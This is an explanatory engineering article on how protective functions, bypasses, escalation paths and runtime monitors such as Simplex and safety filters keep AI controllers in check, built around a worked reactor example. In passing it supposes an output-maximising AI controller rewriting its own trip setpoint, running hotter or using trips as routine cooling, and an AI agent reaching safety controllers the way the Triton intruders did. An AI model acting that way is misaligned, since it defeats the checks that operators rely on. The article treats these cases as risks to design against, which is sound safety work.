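# Override, bypass and escalation paths in AI-controlled systems: independence, calibration, testing and governance

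## The parts of a protected system

When an AI system runs a chemical plant, drives a vehicle or operates software tools, the people responsible for it usually want a way to stop it that does not depend on its own judgement. Examples include an emergency-stop button, a switch that cuts the heating when a tank gets too hot, and a rule that no payment above a certain size leaves the bank without a signature. Most of the theory behind such devices comes from process plants, aircraft and nuclear power stations, where they guarded against an ordinary controller or a human mistake. The same questions arise when the controller is an AI system: what can stop it, how often will that fail, and who can switch the protection off?

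The subject has become pressing because operators are now connecting AI to physical equipment. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other government agencies concerned with cyber security, from seven countries in all, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical processes. The guidance lists "safety-process bypasses" among the significant risks of AI in industrial control. It warns that attackers can manipulate AI into getting around functional safety measures, and adds that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. The guidance is voluntary, and it describes risks rather than counting accidents. It also says that the AI now used close to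 machinery consists mainly of small predictive models, while language models are typically confined to the business side. A plant run entirely by AI is therefore somewhat ahead of the practice the guidance describes.

### An AI-run reactor

Suppose an AI system runs a chemical reactor. No such plant exists, and the numbers below are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

The **AI controller** is the AI system that normally runs the plant. Here it sets the flows of raw material and cooling water. The vessel reaches 190 °C in normal operation and is damaged at 240 °C. Its contents heat up by at most 0.5 °C per second, so a runaway from normal operation takes at least 100 seconds to reach the damage temperature. About once every two years, a fault such as a bad command from the controller or a failed pump would raise the temperature to 240 °C if nothing intervened.

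A **protective function** exists only to detect a dangerous condition and bring the system to a safe state. The reactor's consists of a temperature sensor, a small logic unit and a set of valves that shut off the raw material and open the cooling fully. The process industry calls this arrangement a safety instrumented function. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* shows the same arrangement for a storage tank, where the ordinary control system fills the tank and a dedicated level sensor, logic unit and valve prevent overfilling.

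A **safe state** is a condition in which the system can remain without causing the harm in question. *Functional Safety* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2009), an unaltered reprint of the 2003 first edition of the international standard IEC 61511-1, notes that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the process, and that a plant may have to pass through several intermediate states before reaching a safe one. The reactor is a mild case, since its cooling water has to keep running after the raw material stops.

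The **trigger** is the measured condition that starts the protective function. The **setpoint** is the numerical value at which the trigger fires, and a **trip** is the automatic move to the safe state. The reactor's setpoint must be between 190 and 240 °C, far enough below 240 °C for the valves to act in time.

Not every warning calls for a trip. An **escalation path** is the route by which a warning reaches a person or system with authority to act, with a deadline for responding and a default action if no response comes. In the reactor, an unusual cooling-water reading might go to the control-room operator, and if the operator doesn't answer within a fixed time, the plant reduces the flow of raw material. An **action rule** specifies in advance what happens when a trigger fires, who acts, and by when. The 100 seconds between normal operation and damage are too short to work out a good rule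 during the event.

### Who overrides whom

People use "override" for actions that have opposite effects. In its main sense, an **override** is an action by a person or a protective function that replaces the controller's command.

In a manual override, an operator who dislikes what the AI controller is doing shuts off the raw material by hand. The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires a manual means of working the final valves or switches, such as an emergency-stop button. This means must be independent of the protective function's logic unit unless the safety specification directs otherwise. An independent button still works when the logic has failed.

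The protective function overrides the AI controller automatically. When the temperature reaches the setpoint, the valves move, and the controller's instruction to keep feeding the reactor has no further effect. The same text requires that the plant then stay in the safe state until someone starts a reset, again unless the specification directs otherwise. This is important with an AI controller because one that could resume feeding as soon as the temperature dipped might repeatedly drive the reactor back to the setpoint, and the protection could fail each time.

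In the remaining direction, a person or the AI controller itself acts on the protective function and keeps it from working. Plant staff often call this an override too. The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* groups "bypass", "override", "defeat" and "inhibit" as ways of preventing a safety system from doing its job, whereas Automation Forum's *IEC 61511 Safety Bypass and Override* separates disabling the function (a bypass) from forcing a device or a logic state to a set value (an override). The clearer word for the result is **bypass**, a deliberate or accidental condition in which a protective function cannot act although the system is running. CISA uses the word differently when it writes of bypassing the AI system itself, which means running the plant without the AI and takes no protection away.

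Technicians may need to bypass a protective function to test or repair it, sometimes while the plant is running. It is hard to think of a legitimate reason for the AI controller to do so, since the controller is one of the things the function guards against. Even without malicious intent, a controller trained to maximise output could learn to adjust the function's setpoint if it has write access. Whether it has that access depends on how thoroughly the designers separate the controller from the protective function.

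### Two ways to fail

If a protective function does not act when the plant is in danger, engineers call this a dangerous failure. If it acts when the plant is not in danger, they call this a safe failure or a spurious trip.

Dangerous failures differ greatly in how long they last. If the equipment's own diagnostics reveal the fault, repair may take a few hours, according to Lundteigen and Rausand. A fault that the diagnostics miss lasts until the next test or real emergency. For example, a valve that has rusted open looks like a healthy open valve until somebody tries to close it.

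Spurious trips are immediately obvious, and they reduce production. The term "safe failure" fits them only if the safe state is safe to enter at any moment, which may be roughly true for a reactor but is not for a car on a motorway. CISA warns that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further errors. Repeated spurious shutdowns also give a crew a motive to bypass the function that caused them. The industrial standard therefore requires designers to state a maximum acceptable rate of spurious trips alongside the reliability they need.

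### Putting a number on protection

A **demand** is an occasion on which the plant needs the protective function. The **probability of failure on demand** (PFD) is the chance that the function does not work when needed. The function reduces the risk by a factor of 1/PFD. With a PFD of 0.01, it works on average in 99 of 100 demands and reduces the risk by a factor of 100.

The standard sorts protective functions into four **safety integrity levels** (SIL) by their average PFD, each level ten times stricter than the one below.

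| Level | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 |

These bands come from the 2003 edition. The current edition, *Functional safety* (2017) from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), still has levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Single functions at SIL 4 are rare in the process industry, and under the 2003 edition, designers should avoid them where they reasonably can, because such performance is so hard to achieve and maintain for the life of a plant.

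Where does a PFD come from? For a simple device the calculation takes a few lines, and NTNU's *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives it in full. Let λ be the rate of hidden dangerous failures and τ the time between tests. Assume that each test finds any hidden failure and that repair leaves the device as good as new. Immediately after a test the device works. At a time t later, the chance that it has silently failed is

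1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt,

an approximation that holds while λt is small. The chance climbs from zero after one test to about λτ just before the next, then drops back to zero. An emergency can arrive at any point in the interval, so the figure that matters is the average:

average PFD = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2.

It is half of λτ because the line is straight and starts at zero.

Suppose the reactor's whole chain from sensor to valves has 0.01 hidden failures a year and technicians test it once a year. The average PFD is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, a risk reduction factor of 200, which falls in the SIL 2 band. (The exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ), gives 0.00498.) The failure rate is invented but plausible. It is about 1.1 failures per million hours, and Lundteigen and Rausand use rates of one and two per million hours in several of their worked examples.

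Dangerous excursions occur 0.5 times a year, and the protective function misses 0.005 of them. Damage should therefore occur 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 times a year, or about once in 400 years, compared with once in two years without the function. For a single reactor, this is a chance of 1 in 400 each year, or roughly 5 per cent over a working life of twenty years. A company with a hundred such reactors should expect to damage one about every four years.

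Lundteigen and Rausand point out that the PFD is also the average share of time during which the function is out of action. For the reactor, 0.005 of a year is about 44 hours, but this is an average over many years. In about ninety-nine years out of a hundred, the test finds nothing wrong. In the remaining year, it finds a function that has been out of action for six months on average, while the plant ran normally and everyone believed it was protected.

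Two of the formula's limits bear directly on AI. First, it suits a function that faces a demand less than once a year and operates independently of the main control system. If one fault can both cause the emergency and disable the protection, multiplying 0.5 by 0.005 gives far too low a result. Second, the formula deals with parts that wear out. A programming mistake does not wear out, and an annual test that returns the software to its original condition leaves the mistake in place. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* describes the average PFD as mainly a measure for hardware, and an on-demand software function as better represented by a chance of failure at each demand that does not change over time.

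The demand rate also needs scrutiny, because a vendor may well claim that its AI controller rarely causes dangerous demands. The 2003 standard limits how much credit designers may give to such a claim. Unless the controller itself meets the standard, they may not assume a rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous demands per hour, or about one in eleven years. The reactor's rate of one in two years is more pessimistic than this minimum. Designers also may not rely heavily on the controller as a protection. Derbyshire (2016) explains in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* that the second edition allows an ordinary control system a risk reduction factor of at most 10.

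### The same parts in a vehicle and in a software agent

In a self-driving delivery van, the driving software is the AI controller. The protective function is a separate braking unit with its own radar, which trips when an obstacle comes too close. The safe state is the van stopped out of traffic, which braking alone cannot always achieve. A safety driver who grabs the wheel overrides the AI. Disconnecting the radar for a workshop test creates a bypass, which remains in place if the mechanic forgets to reconnect it. When the driving software encounters roadworks it cannot interpret, it requests instructions from a remote operator. This escalation path has a deadline of a few seconds, after which the van pulls over by default if no instructions have arrived. The protective function can fail in two ways, by braking too late for a pedestrian or by braking hard for a plastic bag with a lorry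 close behind.

An AI agent is software that uses AI models to take actions on its own initiative. Suppose an agent maintains a company's customer database. The protective function is a gate outside the agent that blocks any command to delete more than a handful of records and withdraws the agent's access. The safe state is a database that the agent can no longer alter, with half-finished changes undone. An administrator who cancels the agent's job overrides it. An engineer who lends the agent a more powerful password to speed up a migration creates a bypass if commands under that password no longer pass through the gate. Blocked commands go to the engineer on duty and stay blocked if the engineer doesn't reply. The reactor's protection faces one demand in two years, whereas a busy agent might send the gate ten dangerous commands a day. A gate that let through one in 200 of those commands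 would fail about every twenty days.

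## Keeping the protective function independent of the AI controller

The reactor's figure of one damaging event in 400 years assumes that failures of the protective function are unrelated to the AI controller's mistakes. A **common-cause failure**, in which a single cause disables two things that the designers expected to fail separately, breaks that assumption. For example, if one temperature sensor feeds both the controller and the protective function and its reading sticks at 190 °C, the controller keeps heating the vessel because the temperature appears normal, and the protective function never trips.

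Even a small share of such cases changes the result a great deal. Suppose that in 5 per cent of dangerous excursions, whatever caused the excursion has also put the trip out of action. The trip then fails in all of those cases and in 0.005 of the others, so its real PFD is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.05475, or about 0.055.

With 0.5 excursions a year, damage occurs about 0.027 times a year, or once in 37 years. Over a 20-year working life, the chance of damage rises from about 5 per cent to about 42 per cent. More frequent testing barely helps because it does nothing about the shared cause. Testing twice a year halves the 0.005, but the overall probability of damage per excursion falls only to 0.052. Even if only one excursion in 200 had a shared cause, the damage rate would be roughly double the rate with no shared cause.

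The 5 per cent is an assumption, and operating experience would correct it only slowly. With one excursion every two years, a shared cause would arise about once in 40 years. The designers therefore have to look for shared causes in the drawings and procedures before the plant runs.

### What the standards require

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic protective systems, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. IEC (2016) published the second edition of IEC 61511-1 in February 2016 and amended it a year later. The second edition added a security risk assessment, expanded the rules for counting ordinary control as a layer of protection, and kept a clause on preventing common-cause failures. The requirements below follow the 2003 wording, reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, so anyone designing a plant now should check them against the amended second edition.

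The 2003 edition lets designers either build the ordinary control system to the safety standard or keep it separate and independent enough that it does not compromise the protective function. Building a learned AI controller to the safety standard would be very hard, so in practice its designers have to keep it separate. If one system performs both ordinary and protective functions, all the hardware and software that could harm a protective function counts as part of the protection and must meet its requirements.

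A note in the same text sets two conditions for adequate independence. Neither a failure of the ordinary functions nor programming access to the ordinary software may be able to cause a dangerous failure of the protective function. An AI controller that can write to the trip's setpoint would fail the second condition even if it never did so. The two systems may still exchange operating information.

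Designers must also assess common causes of failure between the layers of protection, and between those layers and the control system. The assessment must consider independence, diversity and physical separation, but it may be qualitative, so a company can comply without estimating the 5 per cent in the calculation above.

IEC 61508 has a related rule for a control system that places demands on protection but is not classed as safety equipment. According to Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System*, a manufacturer's summary, the minimum of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour applies here too. Designers must also show that the system achieves the rate they allow for, identify all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes, and keep it separate from the protective system. Identifying the failure modes is difficult with AI. A simple flow controller can stick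 high, stick low or freeze, whereas a learned controller could produce almost any sequence of commands. Designers can handle this by assuming the worst sequence that the pumps and valves physically allow. The reactor's maximum heating rate of 0.5 °C per second is useful for this reason, provided it is based on the chemistry and equipment and not on the controller's usual behaviour.

### What the two systems might share

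A sensor shared by the controller and the protective function is worse than an ordinary hidden failure, which does harm only when an unrelated emergency occurs. If the shared sensor freezes, it can both cause an emergency and disable the protection against it. The 2003 text allows such a device only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. If the reactor's shared sensor froze dangerously once in 200 years, it would add 0.005 damaging events a year, twice as many as all the other causes together. Two separate sensors can still fail together if they sit in a pocket that clogs with deposit, or if a technician calibrates both with the same faulty instrument.

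Shared valves raise the same problem. If the controller regulates the raw-material valve that the trip must close, a valve that jams open can both start the excursion and prevent the shutdown. A second shut-off valve in the same pipe, which the controller cannot move, avoids this. In the delivery van, the separate braking unit still uses the same brake discs as the driving software. Long, heavy braking by the software could overheat the discs just before the protective function needs them.

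Whether losing power is dangerous depends on the part. A spring can close the raw-material valve when the electricity fails, but the reactor's cooling water has to keep flowing. For parts that do not move to the safe state when they lose power, the standard requires a way to detect the loss and a back-up supply such as a battery.

If the controller and the trip logic run on one processor, an overload or a memory fault can stop both. Separate processors remove that risk but may still run the same software library. A mistaken unit conversion in the library would then give both systems the same wrong temperature.

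The best-known case of moving protection into the controlling software is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) examines six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which massive overdoses killed or seriously injured patients. The earlier Therac-20 had independent hardware interlocks that blocked the beam if the machine was in a dangerous configuration. The manufacturer did not carry all of these over to the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, so the computer that set up the beam also had to check it.

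Leveson and Turner found that the Therac-20 contained a related software error, which did no comparable harm because hardware interlocks stopped the beam. Years of safe operation with that machine were therefore poor evidence about the software. The manufacturer's safety analysis had nevertheless put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. An operator could make the same mistake with an AI controller and, after ten years without an accident, judge the trip unnecessary even though it may be partly responsible for the good record.

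Networks and engineering workstations (the computers used to program the equipment) create a different kind of dependence. In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders accessed the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Some of the controllers shut the process down, and the investigation exposed the intrusion. Nobody was hurt. The security company FireEye, which described the attack that December, judged that the attackers had probably not intended the shutdown and were developing the ability to cause physical damage. The plant's dedicated safety controllers had their own logic, which protects well against random faults in the ordinary controller but does little to stop someone who can change the safety controllers themselves.

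Engineers should therefore keep programming access to the protective function closed, preferably with a physical lock, except during authorised work. Otherwise, an AI agent with an account on the engineering network could gain the same access as those intruders, whether an attacker was steering it or it had misunderstood a task. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 already requires the hazard analysis to cover "malevolent or unauthorised action", as quoted in an RVS text on the standards' security requirements.

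The protective function and the control system can also share alarms. If a fault in the protective function leaves the plant relying on an operator to respond to an alarm, the 2003 text counts that alarm as part of the protection and requires it to be independent of the ordinary control system. If an AI controller filters or summarises alarms for the control room, this alarm should therefore have another route to the operator that does not pass through the controller.

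The same people may also work on both systems. If they misunderstand the chemistry, they can build the same error into the controller and the trip, and separate wiring will not reveal it.

### Separate, integrated and common architectures

In practice, plants differ in how far they take separation. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), an industry group's guidance for plant operators, describes four arrangements.

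| Architecture | What stays separate | What the two systems share |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Logic units, input and output modules, networks and workstations, often from different suppliers | No data connection |
| Interfaced | The same | A simple data link between the logic units |
| Integrated | Logic units, input and output modules | A network, and sometimes the engineering workstation |
| Common | Input and output modules, and in some designs the processors | The logic unit |

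The Association called the air gap a "legacy concept" and said that integrated systems were increasingly prevalent, but found that common systems were still few. A fully separate arrangement costs more because the plant has to buy and maintain two sets of equipment and train people on both. It also creates more opportunities for a technician to miswire a cable or an engineer to confuse units of measurement.

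Another argument for integrating control and protection is that a single supplier has to address common faults explicitly, typically by building in different hardware and software, and an outside body certifies the result. When a plant buys the two systems from different suppliers, their separate design teams give some assurance against a common fault, but nobody may have checked what the products have in common. The Association accepts this argument for the equipment but is more concerned that one engineer may end up designing, changing and maintaining both systems. It therefore recommends separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate teams.

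Sharing information can also reveal hidden failures sooner. If a computer continuously compares the trip's temperature reading with the controller's, a drifting sensor will show up within hours instead of at the annual test. If the sensor accounts for 40 per cent of the hidden failures in the reactor's protective function, and the comparison catches 90 per cent of those, the PFD falls from 0.005 to 0.0032. The gain is worth having, but it would be lost if the connection introduced a shared cause of failure in just one excursion in 500.

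The protective function can provide this benefit by sending a one-way copy of the trip's readings to a display or to the controller, without letting the controller send anything back. This interfaced arrangement seems the better choice for an AI-run reactor. The Association observes that engineers change control systems far more often than protective ones, and that cyber security risks grow with integration. Regular retraining of the AI would add to those changes. In a common architecture, engineers would make each change in the equipment that also holds the protection, and somebody would have to show each time that the change had not affected the protection.

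### Why a second channel helps less than it appears to

Designers often respond to a high PFD by adding a second protective channel, meaning a complete chain from sensor to valves. Suppose the reactor has two identical channels and either one can trip the plant. Each has 0.01 hidden failures a year, and technicians test both annually. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both are dead at a time t after the test is (λt)², and the average over the interval is

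(1/τ) ∫₀^τ (λt)² dt = (λτ)²/3 ≈ 0.000033.

That is a risk reduction factor of 30,000. On paper, two devices that each belong in the SIL 2 band have reached SIL 4.

The **beta-factor model** corrects this by assuming that a fraction β of each channel's failures strikes both channels at once. The common failures behave like those of a single device with failure rate βλ, and the rest behave like those of an independent pair:

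PFD ≈ βλτ/2 + [(1 − β)λτ]²/3.

| β | Common-cause part | Independent part | Total PFD | Share from common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000033 | 0.000033 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.000050 | 0.000033 | 0.000083 | 60% |
| 5% | 0.000250 | 0.000030 | 0.000280 | 89% |
| 10% | 0.000500 | 0.000027 | 0.000527 | 95% |

Common-cause failures account for more than half of the PFD once β exceeds about 0.7 per cent. With β at 10 per cent, adding a third identical channel would reduce the PFD only from 0.000527 to about 0.0005, whereas reducing β to 5 per cent would nearly halve it. Money is therefore better spent on making the second channel different, with another type of sensor in another part of the vessel, than on adding a third identical channel.

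The values of β in the table are illustrative. An annex to Part 6 of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) gives a method for quantifying common-cause failures, but the method covers only hardware. A programming mistake copied into both channels disables both whenever the condition that triggers it arises, so β for that fault is effectively 100 per cent.

A second channel does not help with causes that the protection shares with the AI controller. If the causes of 5 per cent of excursions still disable the whole protective function, two channels with β at 10 per cent give a real PFD of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.000527, or about 0.0505. Damage would then occur about once in 40 years, compared with once in 37 for a single channel.

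### When the AI controller causes more demands

An AI controller can also raise the risk without changing the protective function. If hotter running yields more product, a controller trained to maximise output may settle at 200 °C instead of 190 °C. The fastest runaway then reaches the damage temperature in 80 seconds instead of 100, and small disturbances that used to die away now reach the trip setpoint. A controller trained in a simulator that penalises trips only lightly might use them as a normal way to cool the vessel.

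Suppose demands rise from one every two years to two a year. Multiplying by the PFD of 0.005 gives 0.01 damaging events a year, or one a century. The predicted risk has quadrupled, even though the protective function is as reliable as before and passes the same tests.

At this point the multiplication is no longer reliable. It works when the annual test usually reveals a hidden failure before a demand does. With ten demands a year, it predicts 0.05 damaging events a year, or one every twenty years. Leaving shared causes aside, that rate is impossibly high, because damage requires the protective function to have failed, and it fails only once in a hundred years.

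A better estimate asks how likely it is that at least one demand arrives between the failure and the next test. Let δ be the number of demands per year. A failure is equally likely at any point in the test interval, so the rate of damage is

λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−δτ))/(δτ)].

For the original 0.5 demands a year, this gives 0.0021, close to the 0.0025 from simple multiplication. It gives 0.0057 for two demands a year and 0.009 for ten. As demands become more frequent, the rate of damage approaches the failure rate of the protective function, and the annual test helps less.

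This is why the standards use a different measure for frequent demands. The first edition of IEC 61508-1 (IEC, 1998) set separate targets for low-demand operation and for high-demand or continuous operation. Instrumentation Tools' *Safety Control Systems* uses the PFD below one demand a year and dangerous failures per hour above that. In the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, the hourly scale requires a dangerous failure rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour for SIL 2, and between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ for SIL 1. Designers who use that scale may not take credit for the test interval or for a low demand rate. The reactor's protective function has a failure rate of 0.01 per year, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, so it falls from SIL 2 to SIL 1 when the controller pushes demands past one a year.

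Under the standard, the safety requirements must list the assumed sources of demand and the assumed demand rate. Operators can then compare that rate with how often trips actually occur, especially after an update to the AI.

### Can a second AI model count as independent?

A second AI model that checks the first one's commands is cheap and easy to install, but whether it counts as protection depends on how often both models err on the same case. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this happens far more often than it would if their errors were independent.

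Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often a second model errs when the first does. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. Shared errors matter because a checker that makes the same mistake as the model it checks will approve it. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself.

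Buying models from different vendors makes their errors only slightly more independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that, in a pool of 15 models, the average error correlation on one mixture of tests was 0.53 within a vendor's family and 0.46 between families. On a harder test the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs had predicted about 2 per cent. The observed rate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 cases (95 per cent interval 3.0 to 8.1 per cent), and mistakes in the answer key would also look like universal failure. Still, the result suggests that pairwise correlations are an unreliable basis for estimating how often several models will fail together.

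Models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models, including the older GPT-4o, across 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports an experiment closer to engineering practice. It repeats a 1986 study in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-interception program and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to AI coding agents, varying the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. They then ran a million test inputs through the 48 programs that passed an initial screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115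 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical error, and changing the agent or the language did not remove it.

Redundancy still helped. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. Voting removed the failures unique to one program but not the shared ones. If failures had been independent, the 115 expected coincidences, spread over the 1,128 possible pairs of programs, would come to about 0.1 per pair. A group of three contains three pairs, so the average group would have failed on about 0.3 inputs. Voting therefore cut failures by a factor of three, compared with more than a thousand under independence. The experiment covers only one specification, but it is directly relevant to plants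 where the same coding agent might write both the control software and the trip logic.

Different failure patterns are a poor guide for designers trying to choose models that really differ. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 34 partly correct programs for one problem failed in 16 distinct patterns, but most of these patterns came from the same mistaken approach. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured similarity more directly. They compressed pairs of models' answers together and treated a pair as similar if the joint file was much smaller than expected. Among 38 models, a chance-corrected score of correlated failure was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Choosing models by this measure might roughly halve the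 correlation but would not eliminate it, and the association was weak on several of the ten tests.

A checking model for the reactor should receive the raw sensor readings and the proposed command, but not the controller's explanation of why the command is safe. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that a second agent inherits the first one's misunderstanding if it reads the first one's code or reasoning, and that two agents built on the same model may still make correlated errors if neither does this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that designers should measure the correlation again whenever either model changes. It also notes that an input that fools one learned model may fool another, which matters if someone is attacking the plant.

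None of these experiments involved a plant controller, so they cannot provide a value for the reactor's calculation. But they do remove the justification for multiplying two models' error rates. A cautious designer would treat the second model as part of the control system and claim a combined risk reduction of no more than a factor of 10 for both models, the limit the standard sets for ordinary control. The separate trip, with its own sensor and valves, would still have to provide the rest of the required risk reduction.

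International standards leave some room for AI inside the protective function itself, while CISA's advice on language models is much stricter. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The reactor belongs to the second group. As a technical report, TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. The first part of its successor, the TS 22440 series, is titled "Requirements".

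The second part gives guidance, and its scope in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* again includes conventional functions that protect a system using AI. According to ISO/IEC, the third part, which gives application examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

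## Monitors that take control from an AI controller

The reactor's trip can only shut the plant down, whereas a **runtime monitor**, which checks the AI controller's behaviour during operation, can hand control to a **fallback controller**. This is a simpler controller that engineers have verified, and it may keep the plant running, though less productively. The best-known arrangement of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and a 2001 paper in which Sha described the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity".

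This approach is attractive for AI because engineers do not have to prove anything about the AI itself. They verify the fallback and the switch, which are small enough to analyse. The AI controller may then issue any command from which the fallback can still recover.

### When Simplex switches

A Simplex system consists of an untrusted advanced controller (here the AI), a verified fallback controller, and a decision module that connects one or the other to the plant. Each decision follows the same steps:

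1. The AI controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state that the plant would reach under that command by the time of the next decision.
3. If the fallback could still keep the plant safe from that state, the command goes through.
4. If not, the fallback's command goes to the plant instead.

A monitor needs to check whether the plant can still be kept within its limits, not just whether it is within them now. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. Suppose the delivery van can slow by 5 metres per second each second. From 20 metres per second it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so a monitor that first reacts 39 metres from an obstacle is too late.

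Engineers therefore distinguish admissible states, which satisfy every safety limit at this moment, from recoverable ones. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable set R as a subset of the admissible states: starting anywhere in R, the fallback keeps the system in R from then on. If F(x, u) is the state predicted to follow from state x under command u, the switching rule is:

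pass u if F(x, u) is in R; otherwise use the fallback's command.

If the system starts in R, it stays there. The decision module passes a command only after checking that it leads to a state in R, and a fallback command leads to one by the definition of R. This argument doesn't depend on how the AI controller works.

In the reactor, the trip is the fallback. Suppose the valves and cooling take 20 seconds from the start of the trip to stop the temperature rise. At 0.5 °C per second, the vessel can heat up another 10 °C in that time. The trip must therefore start by 240 − 10 = 230 °C, before any allowance for sensor error. The worst runaway from normal operation reaches 230 °C after 80 seconds.

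Whether the reactor is recoverable depends on how far a trip has progressed as well as on the temperature. If the reactor is at 234 °C with the valves still open, the worst case ends at 244 °C and the vessel is lost. Ten seconds into a trip, a reactor at the same temperature can heat by at most another 5 °C, and the vessel survives.

The interval between decisions also matters. If the monitor checks the temperature once a second, it has to act at 229.5 °C, since the next reading could already be above 230. If it checks every ten seconds, it has to act at 225 °C. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this as a common technique, in which the recoverable set is reduced by a margin based on the fastest possible change and the length of a time step. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead predicts the effect of each command, as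 in the steps above. At 229.8 °C, that method would let the AI controller reduce the feed, whereas the fixed margin would already have caused a switch. However, safety then depends on a model of how the reactor responds to commands.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee also requires the fallback and the decision module to run correctly in every control cycle. This is another reason not to run them on the AI controller's processor.

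### Finding the recoverable set

The reactor's recoverable set can be calculated with one multiplication, but an aircraft or a robot arm has many more variables, and calculating this set becomes the hardest part of the design. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the way engineers describe the set limits what any switching rule can achieve.

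Designers can compute a region of recoverable states in advance and store it. A common choice is the largest ellipsoid in which they can prove that the fallback works. Checking whether a state lies inside it takes very little computing, but for most complicated systems the ellipsoid leaves out many recoverable states, so the fallback takes over when it doesn't need to.

The alternative is to simulate the fallback at every decision. The monitor predicts, for a limited time ahead, the path the system would follow if the fallback took over after the proposed command. The path must stay within the safety limits and end in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as a car at rest or an aircraft circling at a safe height. Hobbs and colleagues note that long predictions are more sensitive to noise and errors in the model. One advantage they describe is that the program that searches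 for escape paths need not be verified, because if it fails to find a new path, the system follows the last one that passed the check.

### Correcting a command instead of changing controllers

A complete switch can be a crude response. Suppose the AI controller requests 100 kg of raw material a minute when the highest recoverable rate is 80 kg. A Simplex switch to the trip would cut the feed to zero, whereas a safety filter would limit it to 80 kg a minute and leave everything else under the AI controller's control.

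The filter chooses the command u that minimises ‖u − u_AI‖², the squared distance from the AI's command, subject to u keeping the system in the safe set. If the AI's command is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged. Researchers who train controllers by trial and error often call such a mechanism a **shield**. Shielding replaces only the unsafe action, so the AI's next safe command still goes through.

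Filtering gives smoother operation than switching, which can wear out valves or throw passengers forward. But the filter must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and it is harder to certify than a switch between two controllers. It may also hide the deterioration of an AI controller. If the controller requests 100 kg every minute and the filter reduces this to 80 without raising an alarm, production looks normal and nobody investigates. Hobbs and colleagues propose measuring how long a safety mechanism is active and how much it changes the commands. They intend these measurements for comparing designs, but a plant could also use them to detect a deteriorating controller.

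### When control may return to the AI

An unlatched monitor returns control to the AI controller as soon as the state is safe again. In the reactor, the controller could then repeatedly drive the vessel back to the setpoint, which is why a tripped plant normally stays tripped until it is reset.

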